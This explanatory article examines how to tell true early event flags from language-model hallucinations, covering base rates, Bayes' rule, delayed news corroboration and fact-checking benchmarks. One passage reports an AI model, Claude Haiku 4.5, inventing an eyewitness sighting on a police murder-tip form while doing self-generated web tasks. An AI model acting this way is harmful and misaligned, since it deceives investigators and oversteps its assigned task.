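# Telling true early signals from hallucinations when a language model flags an event no news source has reported

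## What separates an early signal from a hallucination?

Language models can monitor posts, documents and sensor readings for signs of accidents, outbreaks, attacks and other events. Sometimes a model flags an event that no news outlet has covered. A flag is a statement, made at a recorded time, that a specific event has happened or is under way. It is an early signal if it is true when the model issues it, rests on evidence the model had, and comes before the first news report. It is a hallucination if the model's evidence does not support it. Searching the news at the time of the flag cannot distinguish the two, because the search finds no coverage in either case. Later news does not fully settle the matter either, because it can match a hallucination by chance.

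A false AI-generated alert came true on 3 January 2025. That day, some iPhone users with the BBC News app saw a notification that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, had written it to summarise several alerts. Littler, a 17-year-old darts player, had won only his semi-final the night before, and the software had misread a story about that match, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. On the evening of the alert, Littler beat Michael van Gerwen 7-3 in the final. During the match, a reader joked on BBC Sport's live page that perhaps the alert "wasn't so premature", and The Mac Observer made a similar joke in the title of its article, *Apple Intelligence Correctly Predicted World Darts Champion, or Did It?*

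The Littler alert reported a result rather than predicting one, though the result did not yet exist and the underlying story was about a different match. With two players left in the tournament, a premature alert naming one of them had roughly an even chance of looking right by the end of the night. The same day, Apple's software sent BBC Sport app users an alert saying that the "Brazilian tennis player" Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, apparently after garbling a story about a different player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. Both alerts came from misread stories. Someone who checked at midnight only whether each claim was now true would have marked one right and the other wrong, and would have learned nothing about the software from the difference. The Littler alert was a chance match, a flag that lacked adequate evidence but happened to fit a later real event.

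### Truth and support

Classifying a flag correctly requires asking whether the event had happened or was under way when the model issued the flag, and whether the evidence the model had supported the flag. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four possible combinations.

A flag can be both true and supported. In August 2026 OpenAI gave a surprise talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, with new details of how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. RuntimeWire, a news site whose articles AI agents write, had nobody in the room. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* recounts that RuntimeWire's founder, Ryan Merket, noticed a photo on X containing a QR code for the talk's live captions, captured the transcript and fed it to his agents. According to Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?"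 debate but with AI*, the article went up about six minutes later, and WIRED, one of the quickest outlets with a reporter at the talk, admitted it was beaten by more than three hours. This is about as clear an early signal as the public record offers, although a person found the captions and the agents only read them and wrote the article. The transcript also supports only the claim that OpenAI disclosed certain details, and their accuracy depends on OpenAI.

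A flag can also be supported by evidence and still be false. Suppose a dozen residents sincerely post that the chemical plant is on fire when it is only venting steam, and a model flags a fire. The model read its evidence correctly, but the evidence was wrong, so this is a false alarm, and the remedy is better evidence. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives a case that involves no live evidence. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers, in December 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is false because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

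The clearest failures are both false and unsupported. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and named the area. The model had seen nobody. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Nobody had set the model to watch for news, but it reported a specific observation from a specific place, which is what makes a flag persuasive. The Littler alert also belongs in this group, regardless of what happened later that evening.

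Flags that are true but unsupported are hard to classify. Suppose a model is monitoring posts from a river town. Given three complaints about heavy rain, it flags a collapse of the bridge on the main road. The bridge did collapse ten minutes earlier, but no post mentioned it and the model had no other source. An hour later, the local paper reports the collapse. Any scorecard that compares flags with later news would count this flag as a success with an hour's lead. But it matched the event by chance, and the model will probably flag another collapse if it processes similar complaints next week.

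Researchers do not agree on whether to call the bridge flag a hallucination. Work on automatic summaries has long counted true but unsupported claims as hallucinations. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses the term "factual hallucination" for a claim that is correct about the world but does not follow from the source document. The benchmark *HALoGEN* (2025) likewise counts facts that the provided context does not entail, "even if they are factually correct". *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey by Alansari and Luqman, gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but is not in the reference text.

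Others use "hallucination" only for errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should mean a confident incorrect answer, though only 35% of the hallucination papers in its audit define it as a confident or plausible error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires the evaluator to name a reference world, such as a document, a database or the real world, and counts only claims that are false in that world as hallucinations. Claims that cannot be decided from the reference are labelled "unknown". Under that rule, the bridge flag is not a hallucination, because it is unknown if the reference is the posts and true if the reference is the real world.

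For a monitoring system, the definition by support seems better, mainly because of timing. Bang and colleagues point out that judging factual truth requires an authority outside the model, whereas judging hallucination requires only the material the model had. When a flag arrives, that outside authority does not exist yet, but someone can check the posts, captions or sensor readings behind the flag. Liu and colleagues' "unknown" is still useful for describing a flag that nobody has confirmed or refuted, because its truth is unresolved and it should not be counted as false.

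### Three routes to a flag

A model can flag an event by reading raw material that journalists have not used yet, as RuntimeWire's agents did with the captions. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a more routine version, a pipeline that reads trade-press articles every day and extracts possible leads for reporters. It extracted relevant leads well, at least from tidy professional prose, with an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious leads). It was weaker at judging which leads mattered when that required knowledge of the beat.

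The amount of unreported material varies by subject. *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025) compared Twitter activity with mainstream coverage and found that English-language tweets matched US news most closely, with a correlation of 0.71, when the news lagged by one day. The researchers called this surprising, since online movements more often react to the press. The correlation concerns overall attention, so it does not prove that any particular post came before any particular article. A manual check of the peaks also found events that people discussed on Twitter but that received little news coverage. A correct flag about one of those events might never be confirmed.

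The second route is inference from several clues, none of which reports the event. For example, the plant's public webcam goes dark, the power fails in two neighbouring streets, and ambulances leave the hospital in that direction. A model that flags an explosion from these clues may have good grounds, even though nothing it read mentions one. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), on AI agents in military targeting, presents this as the agents' main advantage over older systems, since they can reason across raw sensor feeds, radio transcripts, intelligence reports and operators' notes all at once. This doesn't establish how often they get it wrong, and there is little evidence on that. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI systems that work from publicly available information, found only one study that had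 measured hallucination. That study's rate was 4%, which is little evidence about other systems.

A model can also hallucinate by completing a plausible pattern from its training. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami and adds a fitting remark about alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, but Murakami is a plausible laureate and the remark resembles what people write about winners. The Littler alert looks similar, because "won", a player's name and "World Championship" go together very easily, though Apple has not explained the error.

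Pattern matching can also produce correct verdicts, so it is hard to detect from results alone. In an experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model judged 800 false claims about eight events on which it had shown no reliable knowledge. It said what it based each verdict on: specific facts, general knowledge, resemblance to a known conspiracy template, or nothing reliable. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics, it reported no reliable basis for 55–63% of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, the share was 17%. Conspiracy stories had surrounded the Forum for years, so the model could draw on a familiar type of story even though it lacked the facts. The percentages are rough because the model reported its own basis and the researchers did not inspect its training data.

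Inference and pattern completion can be hard to tell apart. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a 2026 benchmark for models that describe images, gives its human labellers a usable rule. "This is a street in Paris" is a fair inference when the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, while "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination when the picture shows a generic tropical beach. In both cases the model adds a place name that isn't in the image, but only the tower rules out most of the alternatives. The same rule excludes answers that are more specific than the picture supports, and flags can be too specific in the same way. The dark webcam and the ambulances may support "something serious has happened at the plant", but they do not support "an ammonia tank has exploded, killing four".

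### What a training cutoff rules out

A model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff, and learns nothing afterwards unless someone retrains it or gives it new material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used descriptions of historical events to test models trained only on text from before a set year. Each model's prediction error began to climb around its own cutoff and was higher overall for the years after it. An ordinary modern model, whose training data covers the whole period, showed no such climb. According to the paper, if one of the models with an early cutoff correctly recalls an event from after that cutoff, later text probably leaked into its training data.

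A model with no live input can sometimes guess correctly that the favourite has won a tournament, or that a minister has resigned when the resignation had looked likely for months. But its output depends only on its training and the prompt. If the minister resigned this morning, the model writes what it would have written had the minister stayed, so it cannot have detected the resignation. Rewording the question does not help. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for confident errors that survive every rephrasing they try, and give missing information after a cutoff as one cause.

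Someone assessing a flag therefore needs to know the model's real training cutoff and what live material it received. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models on dated events, found that Grok-4's matched the November 2024 date declared by xAI, but Grok-4's own answer was November 2023. An evaluator who relied on that answer could mistake the model's recall of events from the year in between for prediction.

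### The basic measures and Bayes' rule

Suppose a monitor covers 100 ports for 300 days, or 30,000 port-days, and serious accidents happen on 300 of them. The base rate, the share of all port-days with a serious accident, flagged or not, is 1%. The monitor issues 200 flags, each about a different port-day, and 120 are true. Its precision, the share of flags that are true, is 60%. Its sensitivity, the share of real events that it flags, is 120 out of 300, or 40%. Both figures are reliable only if someone eventually learned the truth about every port-day and had sensible rules for matching flags to later events.

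Lead time is how long before the first published report a correct flag came. It is easy to measure against the wrong baseline. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found that a group of well-connected social media users shared links to news outlets a median of 70 minutes before a random sample of users did (the mean was 199 minutes, so some leads were very long). The links led to articles that outlets had already published, so the group was ahead of other users but had no lead time over the press.

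A detector is well calibrated if the claims it rates at 70% prove true 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a detector useful, because one that assigned the base rate of accidents to every port on every day would be perfectly calibrated but would never pick out an accident.

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

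posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the flag is to be true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds describe how likely it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the flag is true divided by its probability if the flag is false. In the chemical plant example, suppose one in ten past bursts of posts about smoke there turned out to be a fire, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The fire service's public log then lists two engines sent to that street. If such an entry appears in 60% of real fires and 5% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives posterior odds of 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%.

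Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the event happened has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. A flag from a model with no live input is evidence of this kind for anyone who already knows what was known at the model's cutoff. Twenty more posts about smoke may add little if their writers are repeating the first dozen. Multiplying the odds by a new ratio for each post would then push them towards certainty based on a single rumour.

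## Why are most flags of rare events false, even from an accurate model?

When an event is rare, a monitor has far more chances to raise a false flag than a true one. *Small hallucinations, big problems*, by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, gives the example of a language model that searches each day's news reports for a kind of event that turns up a handful of times a decade, or on about 1 day in 1,000. The model misses 1% of real events and reports an event on 1% of the days that have none. When it flags an event, the flag is only about 9% likely to be true, even though the model is right on 99% of days.

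Over a million such days, the event is present on 1,000, and the model flags 990 of them. It also raises 9,990 false flags on the 999,000 days without an event. Only 990 of the 10,980 flags are true, which is 9%, or one in eleven. Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 99 (99% divided by 1%), which gives posterior odds of 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. Kucharski's model uses published news, but the arithmetic is the same for a monitor that uses posts or sensor data.

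Taking the 99% at face value is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel. The table keeps the same model and changes only how common the event is. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free days on which the model raises a flag. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of all flags would be true.

| Event present on | True flags per million days | False flags per million days | Share of flags that are true | False-alarm rate at which half are true |
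|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% | 11% |
| 1 day in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.01% |

As a rule of thumb, most flags are false once the event is rarer than the false alarms. Catching more real events barely improves precision. If the model in Kucharski's example caught every real event, its precision would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting its false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 50%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that label posts. When violations are rare, false positives distort the estimated number of violations far more than missed cases do. Counting each of Kucharski's flags as a real event would make the event seem eleven times as common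 as it is.

Overall accuracy is no guide either, because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% of days, compared with 99% for the model. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns about this problem.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, turns the calculation round and asks how selective a flag must be to reach a given precision. In odds, the requirement is:

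required likelihood ratio = target odds ÷ prior odds

For half of flags to be true, the likelihood ratio must be 99 if the event's base rate is 1%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. For nine in ten flags to be true at the 0.1% base rate, the ratio must be 8,991. A daily monitor that catches 99% of events would reach that ratio only if it raised no more than about one false alarm every 25 years.

Some tools do have false-alarm rates near 0.1%. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that searches PDFs for hidden instructions to language models, and reports running it on all 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The tool flagged three papers (0.09%), all of them false alarms caused by misreading unusual alphabets or very small print. Even with a rate this low, every flag can be false if the thing the tool looks for is absent or if the tool misses the real cases.

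### What published hallucination rates measure

Kucharski took the 1% from a popular leaderboard on which the best models hallucinated in just under 1% of their summaries of a thousand short documents, and he called the assumption optimistic. His description fits the original leaderboard from Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations. Vectara has each model summarise a set of articles, and a second model scores whether the article supports each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail.

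The hallucination rate depends heavily on the articles. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the original 1,000 with more than 7,700, some of them much longer or more technical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate in the new results, 3.3%, while several stronger models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 10%. The scoring is also imperfect. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines the limitations of Vectara's detection model and proposes a different judge.

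Other leaderboards use "hallucination rate" for a different quantity. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall, and its lowest hallucination rate is currently 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial or refusals. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 50 wrong and declines 50, so its hallucination rate is 50%. Another answers 400 correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 540, so its rate is only 10% even though it made more errors. The rate shows how a model behaves when it does not know something, but it cannot be used in Kucharski's calculation.

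Vectara's rate cannot go into this calculation either, because it could be too high or too low as an estimate of false alarms. It could be too high because most unsupported details in a summary, such as a wrong founding date for a company, would never trigger a flag. It could be too low because a monitor's question is more leading. A model asked thousands of times whether there has been an explosion has thousands of chances to mistake a loud bang or a fire drill for one. Vectara's prompt also forbids inference, which a monitor may need in order to piece together an event that no single post describes. And a summary that faithfully repeats a false rumour passes Vectara's test, but a flag based on that rumour is a false alarm.

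Units matter as well. Kucharski's 1% applies to a whole day's reports. If a monitor checks 5,000 posts a day one at a time, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it will raise about 50 false flags every day. To have a false flag on only one day in a hundred, it would need a rate of about one in 500,000 posts, assuming that errors on different posts are independent. (They often won't be, since one ambiguous incident can set off dozens of similar posts.)

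The base rate has to use the same unit as the tool's checks. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models spot fabricated references in scientific papers, cites a count of 53 papers with fabricated references among 4,841 at one conference. For a tool that checks references individually, the right base rate is the share of references that are fabricated, which is well below the share of papers with at least one.

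The only reliable way to learn a monitor's false-alarm rate is to test it on material like the material it will process, including many days when no event occurred.

### A hospital monitor that missed nothing

In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used a model to look for surgical-site infections in the notes of 5,299 patients who had operations in 2023. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. Infection specialists had found 146 infections among these patients by manual review, and the model flagged all 146. It also flagged 1,576 patients whom the specialists had judged free of such an infection. Its specificity, the share of uninfected patients it did not flag, was 69.4%, and its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 8.5%.

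That precision is close to the 9% in Kucharski's example, but for different reasons. The infections were fairly common, at 2.8% of operations, but the model was only about 3.3 times as likely to flag an infected patient as an uninfected one, compared with 99 times in his example. If an equally unselective monitor were used to detect an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about one flag in 300 would be true.

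Likelihood ratios this low also occur outside that hospital. *HALLMARK* estimates that if 2% of references were fabricated, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine, a likelihood ratio of about 2. At base rates of 1–2%, the best tool in the comparison would raise four or five false alarms for each fabrication it caught. Newer models may well do better, and neither task is news monitoring, but both results suggest that Kucharski's 1% was generous.

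Most of the hospital's false alarms had an understandable cause. In a random sample of 50, Miranti and colleagues found that the model had often mistaken harmless collections of fluid for infections, or had taken any mention of "discharge" as a sign of one, even when the notes described it as bloody or watery. It had also flagged patients whose surgery was meant to treat an infection they already had. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* likewise reports that the models' false positives were usually borderline posts rather than innocent ones. A news monitor will probably make similar mistakes, such as reporting controlled burns as wildfires or treating anniversary posts about an old attack as evidence of a new one. Cases like these are usually much more common than the event itself.

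More complete information seems to help. In an earlier study by the same group, an older version of ChatGPT judged bloodstream infections from two progress notes and blood-culture results, with 80% sensitivity and 35% specificity. When the researchers added the missing clinical information, sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity to 75%.

### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

The surgical monitor was useful even though eleven in twelve of its flags were false. Staff who reviewed only the flagged patients would have had 1,722 sets of notes to read instead of 5,299, about two thirds fewer, and would have missed none of the 146 known infections. One specialist said the tool gave more confidence that "a no is really a no". Miranti and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction may be smaller in practice because the hospital already had software that picked out notes for review. Catching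 all 146 infections is also still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%.

Kucharski is more pessimistic, arguing that for someone tracking a very large number of rare events, having a person check every flag would quickly use up the time the model saved. Whether it would depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose a monitor tracks 1,000 kinds of event, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day. With a 1% error rate, it would raise about eleven flags a day, of which one would be true. Checking eleven flags to find one event is a lot of work, but far less than looking into all 1,000 possibilities. His objection is much stronger when each check is slow, or when the false-alarm rate is closer to the hospital's 31%, which would produce over 300 false flags a day.

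Whether to act on a flag depends on the stakes as well as on the probability. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is true, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the net amount saved by acting on a true flag. On average, acting gains *pL* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it pays when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

When one flag in eleven is true, *L* must be more than ten times *C*. For an unreported event, *L* is the value of knowing early. That value may be very small, even for a true flag, if the fire service is already on its way and the news will break in five minutes.

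Suppose a model flags a fire at a chemical plant with a probability of 9%. Calling the plant costs perhaps $10 of someone's time. If an early warning about a real fire saves $5,000, the call is worth making at any probability above 0.2%. A public alert telling the neighbourhood to evacuate needs a much higher probability. If a false alert costs $2 million in lost work, road accidents and people ignoring the next alert, while a true one saves $6 million, the threshold is 25%, so the same flag justifies the call but not the alert.

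The call may also change the probability. If the plant's operator confirms the fire, the alert may become worthwhile a few minutes later. A commenter on Kucharski's article compared this to HIV testing in the 1980s, when laboratories used a sensitive test, ELISA, to catch as many infections as possible and then a second test, the Western blot, to rule out false positives. The commenter asked what could serve as the second test for language models.

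The hospital's specialists could settle a flag by reading the patient's notes, but an editor with a flag about a distant town has no such record. For many people, the obvious alternative is to search for other news reports, which takes seconds, and a match is very strong evidence. Suppose that, once journalists have had time to cover real events, a search finds an independent report for 90% of true flags and for only one false flag in 1,000. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 900, which raises the odds that a flag is true from 1:10 to 90:1, or about 99%. True flags that come before the coverage fail the same search, but an editor who has just chased ten false alarms in a row may understandably insist on a match before committing much time or money.

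## Why does checking against the news discard the earliest detections?

An editor who acts on a flag only if another outlet has already reported the event is using a corroboration check. This check rejects every early signal when it is first flagged, because no outlet has reported the event yet. A better model or search engine would not change this.

Checking against the news can still look accurate. Suppose a monitor issues 1,100 flags about events that no outlet has covered, and 100 of them are true, the same one in eleven as in Kucharski's example. An immediate news search finds no match for any flag, so the editor discards all 1,100. That decision is right for 1,000 of them, or 91%. The editor may never notice the other 100, because those stories look like ordinary news when they break.

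### Searching again later

The editor could keep the flags and repeat the search. For a true flag to pass a check at time *t* after the flag, somebody has to report the event at some point, and the first report has to appear before *t*. The share of true flags that pass is therefore:

*q*(*t*) = *c* × *F*(*t*)

Here *c* is the chance that anyone ever reports the event, and *F*(*t*) is the share of eventually reported events whose reporting delay is shorter than *t*. When the model flags the event, *F* is zero, so *q* is zero. *q* cannot rise above *c*, however long the editor waits.

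The table applies the formula to the 1,100 flags, using invented numbers. It assumes that 80% of the true events eventually reach the news, that no false flag matches a news report, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution with a median of three days. Among events that eventually get reported, one still unreported after a week is therefore as likely to make the news in the next hour as one flagged this morning. These delays give *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/3), where *t* is in days.

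| Time of check | Share of delays already over, *F*(*t*) | True flags that pass | True flags without a match | Chance that an unmatched flag is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 0 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 1 day | 21% | about 16 | about 84 | 7.7% |
| 3 days | 50% | 40 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 7 days | 80% | 64 | 36 | 3.5% |
| 14 days | 96% | 77 | 23 | 2.3% |
| 60 days | 100% | 80 | 20 | 2.0% |

After two weeks, 77 of the 100 true flags pass a check against the news, which is useful for recording the monitor's performance. The check doesn't help with early warning, because a flag passes only once the event is in the news. Early checks also favour the flags with the shortest lead times. A check after one day passes only flags that preceded the news by less than a day, half of them by less than about 11 hours, and rejects a flag that was a week ahead.

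The delay also distorts scores. Counting only flags matched to a news report within one day as true would put the monitor's precision at 1.5% instead of 9.1%, so a fair score has to correct for the delay.

Real delays probably vary more than an exponential curve implies. A fire in a city centre may be in the news within the hour, while an outbreak in a remote district may take weeks. Some events are never reported, like those that Twitter users discussed and the press largely ignored in the #StopAsianHate study. The formula also assumes that the search finds every report once it exists. If it misses some, even fewer true flags pass.

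### How much an empty search should count

An empty search is weak evidence against a flag. The chance of finding no report by time *t* is 1 − *q*(*t*) if the flag is true, and 1 if it is false, assuming searches for false flags never return a match. The likelihood ratio for an empty search, which goes into Bayes' rule, is therefore 1 − *q*(*t*).

After one day in the example, the ratio is about 0.83. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 10 by this ratio lowers the probability from 9.1% to 7.7%, which should change very few decisions. In the earlier chemical-plant example, calling the plant was worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, and that remains true after a day without news if the warning is still useful. After two weeks, the ratio is 0.23 and the probability is down to 2.3%, but by then an early warning has probably lost most of its value.

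The ratio never falls below 1 − *c*, because some true events never reach the news, so silence is only weak evidence against a flag where coverage is thin. If only 20% of true events were ever reported, two weeks of silence would lower the probability that a flag is true from 9.1% to just 7.5%. For an explosion in the centre of a capital, the chance of coverage might be 98% and the median delay two hours, so a day without a report would lower that probability from 9.1% to 0.2%. An editor who treats silence the same way in both cases will discard good flags from places with few reporters and may keep bad flags too long when they come from places with many reporters.

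Some fact-checking guidelines use the same reasoning. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each labelled by annotators against evidence from the web. Annotators had to decide when an empty search justified "refuted" and when it justified only "not enough evidence". One claim was that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. The guidelines allow "refuted" if other announcements from the same body are easy to find, since a real announcement would be among them. Here the official channels did not publish in English, so an English-language search could easily have missed a real announcement, and the right label was "not enough evidence".

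Under the guidelines, an annotator who finds no record of a nationwide curfew in Kenya before the pandemic similarly cannot rule one out, because records of it might never have reached the internet. For a claim about new Indian banknotes, the annotator first asked where the central bank announces currency changes and then searched there. An editor checking a flag about a factory explosion should likewise work out who would report it, in what language and how soon, and search those sources before drawing any conclusion from a lack of results.

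Researchers disagree about how much the absence of evidence should count against a claim, even when information is plentiful. The *AVeriTeC* guidelines allow annotators to refute "Shakira is Canadian" because so much is known about her and none of it suggests a link to Canada. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) wanted annotators to label the same claim "not enough info" in *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia calls her Colombian, but she could hold two citizenships, and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. *FEVER*'s rule is easier to apply consistently, but *AVeriTeC*'s is more useful for monitoring because it lets two weeks without a report of an event in a capital city count as some evidence that the event didn't happen.

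### "Unsupported" and "false" in fact-checking tools

Many automated tools have no label for "not enough evidence", or drop it before they calculate a score. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used measure of how factual a model's writing is. It breaks a text into short statements, each with one piece of information, and checks them against a knowledge source, which in the main experiments was Wikipedia. The score is:

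number of supported statements ÷ number of statements

A statement lowers the score equally whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 "not supported" statements from Perplexity, an AI search service. In 43% of cases, a single sentence on Wikipedia contradicted the statement. Another 23% were errors that could be found only by reading a whole page, often because the page lacked something it should have included if the statement were true. One example was the statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, which his page did not mention. That omission is poor evidence that he made no donation, though it may be good evidence against a leading film role if the page doesn't mention one.

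*FActScore* was designed for biographies, where this matters less than for news. But Min and colleagues suggested extending it to recent events by using a collection of news articles as the knowledge source, which would make it a corroboration check. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same formula.

Searching the live web does not remove the problem. SAFE, a 2024 tool described by Bang and colleagues, also splits a text into separate facts, then searches Google for evidence on each. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example of SAFE failing on a fact that was already public. SAFE labelled a statement about Antonio Gasalla's appearances in numerous plays unsupported because the short search extracts did not mention them, although his Wikipedia page did. A statement about an event from ten minutes ago is far less likely to be labelled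 supported.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows how much information a two-way label can lose. Human annotators compared 320 claims from model responses with Google results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the last two groups into "unsupported" in later experiments. Only 16 of those 144 claims had any evidence against them, and for 7 of the 16 the search results conflicted. Many of the other 128 may still have been false, but the search had not shown it.

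A strict criterion can also cause correct statements to be labelled as hallucinations. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a person checked 900 answers from three small models for factual errors, and other models then judged the same answers. When the prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response, GPT-5.4 labelled as hallucinations 381 of the roughly 500 answers that the person had accepted. When a second prompt told the judge to count only contradictions and false details, that number fell to 76, but GPT-5.4 missed 47 real hallucinations instead of 4. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected only 84 answers under the first prompt and 54 under the second, so the two judges seem to have applied the first prompt's criterion quite differently.

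An explicit "refuted" verdict is not always reliable either. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 claims that an automatic verifier had marked as refuted after checking them against a set of medical guidelines. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with them, and 50 were claims that the guidelines did not contradict and that were correct according to outside sources.

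Duong and Do (2026), in *Social news factuality verification using large language models*, apply the rule to social media. Their system groups 723 Vietnamese posts with 1,042 articles from trusted outlets by event. GPT-4 extracts the claims in each post and marks each one true or false using the trusted articles in the same group. The human annotators who built the answer key marked a claim true if those articles supported it and "false otherwise". A single false claim makes the whole post "unverified". If a witness's post repeated nine reported facts about a flood and added one that the articles didn't contain, such as a breached dam, the whole post would be marked unverified.

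The system did well on this dataset, with an F1 score of 88.9% for claims and 92.1% for whole posts. But the dataset provided an average of three supporting articles per claim. The scores show that GPT-4 can compare posts with existing coverage, but they give very little evidence of how it handles posts that appear before any news coverage.

#### Counter-evidence that nobody publishes

Professional fact-checkers rarely reject a claim only because they find no support for it. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) analysed how PolitiFact and Snopes had handled 75 false or mostly false claims. The fact-checkers refuted 20 of them (27%) with evidence that made the claim impossible, such as contrary statistics. For 5 (7%), they relied on the absence of any trustworthy support. For 49 (65%), they traced the claim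 to its source and showed that the claimant had misread the source or that the source was not credible.

One of the claims was that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Glockner and colleagues point out that, before the fact-check, nobody would have written that vaccine production does not kill sharks. The fact-checkers had to find the reason behind the claim, a mistaken assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil from sharks. Their article then provided the missing counter-evidence. An automatic system that learns from such articles can look better than it is, because no such article will exist when a new claim appears.

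Hallucinated flags are even harder to check against the news. If a model invents a bridge collapse, no local paper will report that the bridge is still standing. Waiting can confirm many true flags but will directly refute few false ones, so most false flags are never resolved. Counting every old unresolved flag as false would still mislabel some true ones. In the example, 20 of the 1,020 flags left after two months are true.

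The temptation to treat unsupported claims as false is also stronger in fact-checking because so many of the claims are false. Glockner and colleagues found that less than 10% of the claims PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct. A rule of "false unless supported" will seldom get the verdict wrong there. *AVeriTeC* notes that many fact-checking agencies mark claims as refuted when they find no supporting evidence. Its annotators were told to label those cases "not enough evidence", whatever the agency had said.

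#### Which reference the support must come from

Two sets of annotation guidelines from 2026 count unsupported claims as hallucinations. *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition for detecting hallucinations, counts any unsupported real-world claim that a model presents as fact. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* does the same for factual claims that annotators cannot verify from the picture. Both are more lenient with openly uncertain statements.

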